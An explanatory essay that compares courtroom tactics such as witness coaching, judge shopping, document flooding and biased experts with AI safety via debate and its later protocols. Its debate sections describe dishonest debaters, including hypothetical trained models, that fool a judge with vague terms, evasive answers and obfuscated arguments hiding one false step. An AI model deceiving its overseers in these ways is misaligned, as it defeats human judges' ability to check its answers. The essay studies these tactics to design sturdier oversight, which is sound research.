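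Fluet and Lanzi's figures can illustrate how the effect of preparation depends on which witnesses benefit. Suppose that preparation reduced the failure rate of honest owners from 44% to 20%, while 85% of owners hiding a report still failed. If the cross-examiner kept the same questions, the judge would make 103 errors among the 302 owners instead of 127. Suppose instead that the honest owners' failure rate stayed at 44% and coaching reduced the rate for owners hiding a report to 44% as well. The judge could then learn nothing from a failure, so he should ignore it, and he would again make 127 errors. Preparation is therefore valuable if it protects only honest witnesses, but a party with something to hide can hire the same trainer.

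### Questioning a copy of the opponent

In AI debate, as in court, a party can escape a difficult question by changing what it claims to have meant. A research team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when it held debates with people in place of AI debaters. One debater defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

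In the early debates, which had few rules, even able judges who spent about an hour on a question did not reliably reach the right answer. Debaters defending wrong answers pretended not to understand questions or changed the subject by asking their own. The team then had debaters break their arguments into smaller claims and focus on one disputed claim at a time. The dishonest debaters responded by exploiting vague terms.

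The team illustrated the trick with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can defend the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, and the second by listing 5 and 7. Each claim is true if "between" includes both end numbers, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

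With primes, an opponent could point this out. That was much harder in a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg displaced more water once the air escaped, so the tub would overflow. The premise was true only if "the iceberg" meant the ice without the air, but the conclusion required it to mean the ice and air together. Explaining this took more words than the debate allowed, and judges found the explanation hard to follow.

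To fix this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. An AI model's operators can create such a copy by running the model again with only the earlier part of the transcript. The copy has to define "between" without information about which claim its original will need to defend. If it says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left. If it includes 5 in both ranges, the questioner can attack the step that adds the two totals. If different copies give different answers, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction.

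The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge needs to read only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. Nobody can copy a human debater, so when one gave an answer that the opponent had not expected, the two went back to the earlier point, settled the answer and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep sending the debate back. The team also suggested using pairs of debaters, with one partner waiting outside to be questioned later, but had not tried it.

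Questioning a copy prevents a debater from adjusting its answer to later events, but a trained model might learn to evade questions in other ways, such as giving the same vague answer every time, as a coached witness repeats a safe phrase. The team hoped that judges would refuse to let a debater rely on a claim it had declined to explain. It also suspected that the game had no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model.

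Questioning copies could also hurt honest debaters. One commentator on the proposal considered a version in which a debater loses outright if its copy gives a different answer. An opponent could then win by asking a question so obscure that two honest copies would probably disagree, much as a lawyer can confuse a truthful witness. Questioning copies also doesn't solve obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw.

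The team reported that the method seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no success rate. Michael and colleagues later let judges question the experts in their debates, but those experts knew what had already been said and could adapt their answers to it. No one seems to have published an experiment that involved training models to debate under the copy rule and measuring whether judges became more accurate.

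## Tactics of experienced participants and the rules against them

A large building firm that is often in court can learn which cases to fight, where to fight them, which engineers to hire and how long to keep the other side waiting, besides getting better at coaching witnesses.

### Repeat players

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 paper by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, gave an influential and openly speculative account of why experienced litigants tend to do better. Galanter called people who seldom go to court, such as an accident victim or a divorcing spouse, "one-shotters". He called those who fight many similar cases, such as insurance companies and prosecutors, "repeat players". They gain much from the experience only if they also have enough money to think beyond the current case. A homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting, for example, is in court constantly but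 gets few of the benefits.

A repeat player can prepare before any dispute begins, because it writes the contract and decides which records to keep. It knows specialists and can spread their cost over many cases. It also gets to know the people who run the court. Galanter quotes an observer of debt cases who noticed that the court clerk was more willing to believe creditors he met regularly than debtors he had never seen.

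Repeat players can also influence the law by choosing which cases reach a judgment. Suppose an owner claims €60,000 because a firm's standard foundation design is defective. If she wins, the precedent will cost the firm another €200,000 in later cases, and if she loses, it will save the firm the same amount. She has a 70% chance of winning. Ignoring legal fees, a trial would bring her €42,000 on average but cost the firm €122,000, so the firm will pay her the full €60,000 to settle. Another owner with a similar claim has only a 20% chance. A trial against him would benefit the firm by €108,000 on average, so it refuses to settle.

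The first owner has no reason to complain, but her case never becomes a precedent. Later judges see mostly the weak claims that the firm chose to fight. Galanter accepts that this strategy has limits. A company's lawyers may fight a case it should settle because settling would make them look bad. Settlements can also influence later cases if claimants' lawyers tell each other about them.

### Do repeat players win more?

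Songer, Sheehan and Haire tested Galanter's account in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), using published decisions of the US federal appeals courts from 1925 to 1988. These courts upheld 72% of the decisions they reviewed, so a party that often defends appeals will win often whatever its skill. To allow for this, the researchers calculated each group's "net advantage", which is its success rate when it appealed minus its opponents' success rate when they appealed against it.

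| Party | Success when appealing | Opponents' success when appealing | Net advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
| Businesses | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
| Federal government | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

In cases against individuals, businesses had a net advantage of 6.3 points and the federal government had a net advantage of 34.5 points. The order of the four groups matches Galanter's prediction, and governments had the advantage in all five periods the researchers compared.

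Studies of most other appeal courts found a similar pattern, though the size of the advantage varied. Songer and colleagues describe a study of the English Court of Appeal in which governments had a 25% advantage over companies, and companies had a 14% advantage over individuals. Canada's Supreme Court also favoured the stronger parties, and preliminary studies found the same in the high courts of South Africa and India. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler and colleagues, 1987) found that stronger parties had an average advantage of only 5 points in 16 US state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970.

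The main exceptions among appeal courts were the supreme courts of the United States and the Philippines. In the American court, the judges' politics explained more than the parties' resources, and in the Philippine court, individuals did better than businesses or governments. *‘To Have and Have Not’* (Khan, 2015) used data on litigants' actual wealth and number of lawsuits in early civil courts. Repeat players tended to be wealthier, but wealth did not affect who won.

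Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat play itself matters. Governments and big companies have experience, but they also have money and power, and judges may trust a government more. The categories are also rough. When Songer and colleagues looked up 50 businesses in their data, only 24 had appeared in the appeals courts during the previous five years. A proper test would compare powerful parties that litigate often with equally powerful ones that don't.

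Lempert also had a less sinister explanation for the governments' success. Private lawyers usually get paid whether or not an appeal succeeds. Government lawyers earn the same salary either way and have more cases than they can handle, so they tend to drop weak appeals. According to figures that Galanter cites, the US government's lawyers appealed only a tenth of their eligible defeats to the Supreme Court, while their opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. A party that selects its cases this carefully should win more often even before a judge who never makes a mistake. None of these studies could show whether the right side had won.

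More recent research separates some of these explanations. *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and colleagues) finds that repeat players do hire better lawyers, and that those lawyers add to their success. But experience seems to matter less when both sides have good lawyers. *The SCOTUS Tournament* (George, Yoon and Gulati, 2025), a study of 7,077 US Supreme Court cases, concludes that an advocate's experience gives a meaningful advantage but does not decide the outcome.

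In *Relationship–Specific Capital in Public Decision-Making*, Immordino, Oliviero and Vasca (2026) examined whether lawyers benefit from knowing particular judges. They counted how often each lawyer at Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation had previously appeared before the same two leading members of a panel. They compared lawyers within the same case and allowed for lasting differences in ability. A typical step up in familiarity (one standard deviation) went with a 5–7% higher chance of complete victory relative to the average. If the average were 40%, that would mean a chance of about 42–43%.

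The more than 2,500 lawyers who answered the researchers' survey found it most plausible that lawyers learn how a panel approaches cases. Lawyers have some reason to prefer this explanation to favouritism. Even if it is correct, it is unclear how this knowledge affects the accuracy of decisions. A lawyer who knows what a panel wants may get to the decisive point sooner, or may simply know which weak argument the panel tends to accept.

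### Choosing the judge

Besides studying judges, some parties can choose theirs. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2022), citing the law professors Jonas Anderson and Paul Gugliuzza, explains that no law requires American federal courts to assign cases at random. If a division of a court has only one judge, anyone who files there knows who will hear the case.

Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became the only district judge in Waco, Texas, in 2018. He said he wanted patent cases and issued an order on how he would run them. The share of US patent cases filed in his district, the Western District of Texas, rose from 3% in 2018 to 24% in 2021, according to the law firm Goodwin (2022). Albright handled 23% of US patent cases that year.

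In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that Waco's patent cases be randomly assigned among 12 judges, so each should then have received about 8% of them. Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023) shows that the distribution changed more slowly than that.

| Period | Patent cases filed in Waco | Share that went to Albright |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 540 | 97% |
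| August 2022 to February 2023 | 403 | 49% |
| March 2023 | 37 | 14% |

One reason is that Albright kept receiving cases related to ones he already had. Cedar Lane Technologies, for example, filed 18 lawsuits in October 2022, and all of them went to him. This helped repeat players most. Data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina show that in the rest of 2022 he received 67% of the patent cases that high-volume plaintiffs filed in the district. The same data imply that he received only about 32% of those filed by everyone else.

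The order was also limited to Waco, as Akin Gump's *New Patent Cases Filed in Waco Will Be Randomly Assigned* (2022) pointed out, so plaintiffs could still pick a judge elsewhere. By April 2026 three judges in other single-judge divisions in Texas were receiving more patent cases than Albright, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026). Kass's *What Patent Litigators Should Know From Q3* (2026) reported that one of the three, Rodney Gilstrap of the Eastern District, received nearly a quarter of the 1,216 patent suits filed nationwide between July and September 2026. Albright once received about the same share.

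Random assignment therefore worked within one court but did not stop plaintiffs from choosing among courts. If it were extended across courts, the parties might have to travel. Gugliuzza asked in Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* what would happen if a Waco company with a good reason to sue at home had its case sent to El Paso, more than 600 miles away.

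The filing figures do not show that Albright decided cases wrongly. A former clerk of his told Bloomberg Law that his court was fair, fast and efficient, and a plaintiff with a good case might well want that. Anderson and Gugliuzza worry more about judges' incentives. In a passage that the advocacy site Patent Progress quotes, they argue that a court that wants patent cases has to please plaintiffs, because plaintiffs choose the court. Random assignment reduces the temptation to please plaintiffs, because a judge can no longer fill his calendar that way.

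### Flooding the other side with documents

A party that has to hand over a damaging document can hide it among thousands of harmless ones. Suppose the builder gives the owner 40,000 emails and files, one of which is a subcontractor's warning that the foundations are too shallow. Copying them costs the builder almost nothing. If a reviewer reads 50 documents an hour and charges €60 an hour, reading them all would take 800 hours and cost the owner €48,000. For €6,000 she could have 5,000 of them read, with a one in eight chance of finding the warning.

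The American federal rules limit this by requiring a party either to produce documents as it ordinarily keeps them or to label them to match the other side's requests. If the warning is in a labelled folder of 2,000 documents about the foundations, the owner can read the whole folder for €2,400. Since 2015 the rules have also expressly required requests for evidence to be proportional to the needs of the case, taking account of the amount at stake and what each side can afford. If a party disobeys an order about documents, the judge can make it pay costs, treat a disputed fact as proved or even decide the whole case against it.

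Limits on requests can help the party with something to hide. A builder can refuse a wide search by arguing that a €60,000 claim doesn't justify it, and the judge has to decide without knowing what the search would find. How well these rules work is also hard to measure, because damaging documents that go unnoticed can't be counted.

Software that sorts documents makes flooding less effective, but other software makes the documents easier to produce. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) mention a complaint-response system that cut a lawyer's work from 16 hours to three or four minutes. They expect AI to reduce the cost of legal aid, but also suggest that large law firms may gain an advantage from their private records, especially in arbitration, where the data are not public.

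### Speed in competitive debating

Student debaters in the United States developed a spoken version of flooding. In a format called policy debate, judges usually treat a point as conceded if the other side doesn't answer it. Debaters so learned to make as many points as they could, and the best speak at more than 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of ordinary conversation. They call this "spreading", from "speed reading".

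Suppose each side has eight minutes, and it takes 60 words to make a point but 90 to answer one. At 300 words a minute, a debater can make 40 points. An opponent who speaks at 150 words a minute can answer only 13 of them, which leaves 27 conceded. If the opponent learns to speak just as fast, she can answer 26, but 14 still go unanswered. The debater needs only one unanswered point that would decide the debate if it were true.

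Debating organisations responded by creating slower formats. In 1971, college coaches founded what became the Cross Examination Debate Association, partly to get away from the fast style. Fast delivery spread there too, and in 1996 the association adopted the same topic as the older policy debate circuit. American high schools introduced Lincoln–Douglas debate, which emphasises values, around 1980, but speed later became common at its national tournaments. Public Forum debate, designed for judges with no debating experience, followed in 2002.

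The choice of judge probably matters more than the name of the format. Former debaters can follow 300 words a minute and may enjoy it, so competitors have little reason to slow down when former debaters are judging. The world championship for university debaters tells judges to decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would, so debaters gain nothing by fitting in extra points if such a voter couldn't follow the speech.

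A judge could also stop treating silence as agreement. An unanswered point would then count only as much as the evidence given for it, so 14 bare assertions would count for little. But this gives the judge more discretion, and a debater may lose to an objection that the opponent never raised. A word limit, common in AI debate, removes the advantage of speaking fast, but making a claim still takes less work than answering it.

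### Hiring agreeable experts

A builder who has worked with many engineers knows which ones tend to blame the soil, so he can hire one of them without asking anyone to lie. The engineer also knows that the builder may not hire him again if his report is unhelpful.

Experts can lean towards a client even when nobody has selected them for their views. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in 2013 by paying about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The researchers had assigned the experts to sides at random, so the difference came from the role.

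The most direct countermeasure is to let the court choose the expert. Kim noted that American judges rarely do this, although court-appointed experts are the better choice in his model when the court can afford enough of them. Since 1999, courts in England have been able to order the parties to use a single joint expert. A shared expert has less reason to please either side, but the expert's mistakes are harder to spot. A rich party can still pay a second expert privately to look for weaknesses in the report, while a poor party has to accept it.

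A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that the source of the pay matters. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In 2013 they reported that these auditors had become more truthful and that the factories they audited had polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

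Australian courts developed another approach, called concurrent evidence or, informally, hot-tubbing, in which opposing experts testify together. The experts first meet and write down where they agree and disagree. In court, the judge then takes them through the disagreements, and they can question each other. In the dispute about the wall, the two engineers might agree that the foundations are 50 centimetres deep and disagree only about whether the trench would have cracked a wall with deeper foundations. An engineer who might exaggerate to a lawyer will probably be more careful in front of another engineer who can correct him immediately.

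Evaluations of concurrent evidence in Australia and England have mostly relied on the opinions of judges, lawyers and experts. These were largely favourable, but they do not show that decisions became more accurate. An experienced party could exploit this format by hiring the expert who argues best in person. A quiet expert who is right may then do worse than under ordinary questioning, where a lawyer makes sure she can finish her answers.

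### Delay and the cost of continuing

Delay helps whichever side can bear it more easily. If the owner has to rent another home for €1,000 a month, a two-year wait costs her €24,000. With a 70% chance of winning €60,000, she expects €42,000 from the trial but only €18,000 after paying the rent. A builder with a bad case can then offer her €20,000 and expect her to accept. Actions in London's Commercial Court took an average of 819 days, more than two years, in 2025, up 60% from 2024, according to Legal Futures.

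Courts can make delay less attractive by adding interest to the award or by making the loser pay the winner's legal costs. In the following example, the claim is again for €60,000 and each side spends €20,000 on lawyers. The figures show what the owner can expect from a trial, before counting any rent.

| Owner's chance of winning | Each side pays its own costs | Loser pays both sides' costs |
|---|---|---|
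| 70% | €22,000 | €30,000 |
| 40% | €4,000 | €0 |
| Worst possible result | −€20,000 | −€40,000 |

Making the loser pay rewards strong claims and discourages weak ones, but it also doubles what the owner could lose. Galanter expected one-shotters to concentrate on avoiding the worst result, while repeat players can accept a loss in one case because they win others. An owner with a 70% chance of winning might therefore give up rather than risk €40,000. A firm that knows this can deter the owner further by hiring more expensive lawyers.

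Florida made the losing side pay the winner's legal fees in medical malpractice cases between 1980 and 1985. James Hughes and Edward Snyder found in 1995 that claimants under this rule won more of their trials and received larger awards and settlements on average. This suggests people with weaker claims were giving up. The results can't show how many people with good claims also gave up, since their cases never reached a verdict.

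Deadlines address delay more directly. The RAND Corporation's 1996 evaluation of reforms in US federal courts found that cases ended sooner when judges took control early, but lawyers worked more hours on them. Shortening the period for exchanging evidence reduced both the length of cases and the lawyers' hours. Parties can exploit deadlines too. A builder can deliver his 40,000 documents on the last permitted day, which meets the deadline but leaves the owner no time to read them, so the judge needs the power to give the owner more time without also giving it to the builder.

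### When lying stops paying

Most of these tactics are legal. For outright lies, such as forged evidence, the question is how large a penalty has to be to make honesty the better choice. Suppose a lie gains a party g if nobody detects it and costs a penalty of s if somebody does. If the probability of detection is d, lying doesn't pay when

(1 − d)g < ds.

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected penalty. With g at 100 and d at 0.2, the expected gain is 80, so the penalty must exceed 400. If d falls to 0.05, the expected gain rises to 95 and the penalty must exceed 1,900.

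The value of d can fall like this even if the number of checks stays the same. Suppose a court investigates 20 of every 100 claims and always detects a lie in a claim it investigates. If it picks the claims at random, d is 0.2. If it always picks the claims above €50,000 and the parties find out, a liar will ask for €49,000. The court still investigates 20 claims, but it now catches a liar only when something else gives him away, perhaps 5% of the time. As a result, a penalty of 500 that used to deter lying no longer does.

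Raising the penalty to 1,900 may be impossible. A family or a small firm can't lose more than it has, and a judge may hesitate to ruin someone over a false date on a photograph. If the largest realistic penalty is 1,000, d has to be above about 0.09. Large penalties also hurt honest people when checks are wrong. If 2% of checks on honest parties wrongly find a lie, checking 20% of files with a penalty of 400 costs an honest party 1.6 on average. Checking 5% at random with a penalty of 1,900 costs 1.9. The averages are similar, but with the larger penalty, the few people wrongly penalized each lose almost five times as much.

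Galanter pointed out that a one-shotter can act as aggressively as he likes without fearing reprisals next time. For a repeat player, being caught once can damage its reputation with the court in every later case, which makes the real penalty larger than the fine. But a repeat player also has far more chances to learn which files the court checks.

### Random checks and the right to know the procedure

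Random selection keeps d from falling as the parties gain experience, because they cannot use past cases to predict whether the court will check the next one. The court should choose which files to check only after the parties have submitted them. Otherwise, a party that learned of a coming check could correct a false statement before submitting its file.

Evidence from outside the courts suggests that raising the chance of a check reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Benjamin Olken studied Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some faced the usual 4% chance of a government audit, and others were told in advance that an audit was certain. In 2007 he reported that certain audits reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. A lot of money still went missing, presumably because audits don't detect everything and detection doesn't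 always lead to punishment.

A court can largely reconcile secret checks with a party's right to know how it will decide the case by publishing everything except the result of the draw. It can announce that it checks one file in five, how it selects the files, what counts as a lie and what the penalty is. None of this helps a liar, since the calculation with d at 0.2 already assumes that he knows the odds. Publishing the method also lets outsiders confirm that the court selects files at random rather than targeting people it dislikes.

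It is harder to stop participants from exploiting what they know about the contents of a check. When builders learned the engineer's checklist in the earlier example, those at fault hid the listed symptoms and the inspection became much less accurate. Keeping the whole checklist secret would prevent this, but a careful builder needs to know what standard he has to meet. The court could publish the standard, for instance that foundations must be at least 60 centimetres deep, and let the engineer decide on the day where to dig. A builder could then pass reliably only by making the foundations deep enough everywhere.

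Some secrets also have to be disclosed once the check is over. If an engineer accuses a builder of hiding a defect, he needs to see where she dug and what she measured, or he can't show that she made a mistake. But experienced parties learn a little from each disclosure about how the engineers work. A large firm that collects the reports from all its cases may eventually notice that the engineers usually dig near the corners, so the court has to vary where they dig as well as which files they check.

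## AI debate: the rules of the game and the proofs about it

A court that checks one file in five will find a lie only by chance. An opponent who knows where the lie is can point it out to the judge, even if the judge understands little of the rest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds on this idea to propose a way of training AI systems whose answers people cannot check directly.

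### The 2018 proposal

Two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the model that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses. The models train by playing it many times, and afterwards a user can ask for an answer without running a debate.

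In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut that, Bob wins. She can't change her answer to Hawaii, because Bali was still a good enough reply to Alaska.

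In a debate, neither model lists everything relevant. Each looks for the one reply that most weakens the other's case, so the judge sees only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. That line is good evidence about the rest only if both models argue well, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the models should do best at equilibrium by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. In their own very simple experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

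### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

Counting primes illustrates the mathematical side of the proposal. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob makes her split the range in half and give a count for each part. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
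|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 up to 8, then 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 up to 12, then 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 up to 14, then 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge adds up a few small numbers and checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Sixteen numbers take four splits, a million take 20 and a billion take 30, so the judge's work grows very slowly. If Alice had given the true total and counts throughout, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

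Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time or memory they need. Let H be the judge's procedure, which takes a question q and the statements made about it and returns true or false. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = true.

A judge with no debaters can settle only questions it can answer quickly itself. With one statement from Alice, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. Each further statement can let it settle harder questions. If the number of statements may grow with the length of the question, a fast judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One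 example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The judge, H, never makes a mistake, and the designer can choose a different H for each problem, whereas a human judge has fixed abilities. The evidence that the debaters reveal must also be genuine. For example, a debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

The result also assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false, which is easy for numbers up to 16 but very hard for numbers hundreds of digits long. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

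### When truth-telling wins

Even if the debaters know everything, a judge may run out of patience before hearing enough. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this with a simple game in which a list of features describes the world. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The judge knows in advance how likely each feature is and updates correctly, but ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. A debater scores higher the more the judge's final belief is closer to its own answer than to the opponent's.

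Truth-telling wins if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With even one more feature, the final error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a house is safe only if all ten of its piers are sound, and all ten are. The judge starts by giving each pier an even chance of being sound. In a ten-round debate, the honest debater shows the judge all ten. In a five-round debate, she can show only five, while her opponent, who has the same amount of time but much less to prove, talks about roof tiles. The judge then puts the chance that the other five are all sound at 1 in 32, or about 3%, and "unsafe" wins.

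Debate fails on other questions for different reasons. If the answer depends on whether the number of sound piers is odd or even, the judge learns nothing useful until someone reveals the last pier. A dishonest debater can also raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The opponent must then spend a turn explaining the solution, or several turns if it has several parts, and the debate may end before she returns to her main point.

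Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speaking changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In their model, if the outcomes of perfectly played debates can differ by as much as 0.4 depending on who speaks last, at least one of those outcomes is wrong by 0.2 or more.

Debate works more smoothly when the pieces of evidence are independent. The judge can then give each a positive or negative weight and add them up, and each debater does best to present its heaviest pieces. Suppose the evidence for a claim has weights 3, 2, 1 and 1, the evidence against has weights 2 and 2, and each side has two turns. The judge hears 5 against 4, a balance of 1, although the full balance is 3. If the weights are logarithms of odds and the judge began undecided, she correctly favors the claim, but with 73% confidence instead of 95%. She can also stop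 early once the losing side has too few turns left to catch up.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Kovařík and Carey's debaters always know the truth about every feature. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they can make obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters in their experiments with people could often construct such arguments.

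Suppose a dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong but not which step is false. If she picks a step at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because she has to guess which half contains the flaw each time, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If the judge decides the debate on the step they end up with, the dishonest debater wins about 999 debates in 1,000, and training rewards each win. Someone would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

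If the judge instead ruled against a long argument whenever the opponent insisted that it must contain a mistake, a dishonest opponent could defeat an honest debater whose 1,000 steps were all correct. Honest and dishonest arguments look almost identical to the judge, because every step she checks in the honest one is right, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that tests show isn't prime but that is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. One of those statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this trick, since proving that a number isn't prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried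 about physics, where they could apparently build convincing obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

In their strategy, the debater starts with a wrong answer and supports it with a claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. If one of the claims turns out to be true, the debater can defend it honestly. If they are all false, the debater has many false assumptions to argue from and can use them to support almost anything.

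Honest arguments in these debates were often long too. Some had about 30 claims before half of the argument was written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims, she should be only 74% sure that all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or if it would be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Researchers have since tried to build debates around both kinds of argument.

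### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, replaces the step-by-step splitting with a complete argument, which the debater defending an answer writes out in steps that a human could judge. The opponent can then look for a mistake in the finished text instead of guessing which half of an unwritten argument contains it.

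The honest debater is guaranteed to win without using much more computing than it would need to solve the problem. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the work is, so the human would read the same small number of sentences for a ten-page contract as for a thousand-page one. The researchers extended the result to human judgments that vary at random, and wrote a version of this proof that a computer can check.

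This only works for problems where a debater can feasibly write everything out. For a large computer program, the debater would have to explain how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If each claim depends on 99 smaller ones, an argument three levels deep ends in 970,299 claims. The human may need to look at only one of them, but the debaters still have to write them all.

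### Putting probabilities on the steps

To avoid this drawback, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims but gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a human can judge.

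Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw, and he wins if neither debater can find it. In the example with 1,000 steps, he can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right, which fits an argument with one false step in an unknown place. Whichever correct step Alice picks, Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she has almost no error to challenge.

But Bob can say the same about 1,000 steps that are all correct, so an honest Alice would also lose if her argument fails whenever any one step fails. She needs a stable argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change whether the main claim is true. For example, a programmer could run many overlapping tests so that the case for her code does not depend on any single test.

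Under this condition, an honest Alice who can also solve the smaller problems can always win. Against a dishonest Alice, an honest Bob can win on average with a similar amount of computing, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore designed to err toward rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. This is safer, but it may leave the supervisor without an answer to questions for which only unstable arguments exist.

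The protection against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average across questions, so she may still get away with some wrong answers. And it assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob adapts to it. If she keeps changing her strategy during training, he may have to keep finding new replies.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of that proof. They later worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the probabilities. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a smaller claim at random to examine further.

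Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice names 66 that she says do. If her conclusion is wrong, at most 49 of the papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her, without knowing beforehand which papers are bad. If she names only 50 papers, one false statement is enough to change the result, so his chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

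Li and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, give each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ. In the first case, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second, each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If Bob picks claims in proportion to these weights and the debate has d levels, then

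P(Bob catches a false answer) ≥ 1/ρ^d.

The table applies this to debates with three levels. The last column shows how many times someone would have to run the debate to be 95% sure of catching a false answer.

| Argument at each level | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 3.9 | 1 in 59 | 174 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
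| 1,000 steps, all of which must be right | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The designer sets the highest ρ that Alice may use. Even with a low ρ, one run isn't a strong deterrent. By the calculation used earlier for random checks in court, a 1 in 59 chance of detection deters lying only if the penalty is more than 58 times the gain. But 174 runs are far fewer than the 970,299 checks needed to cover every claim.

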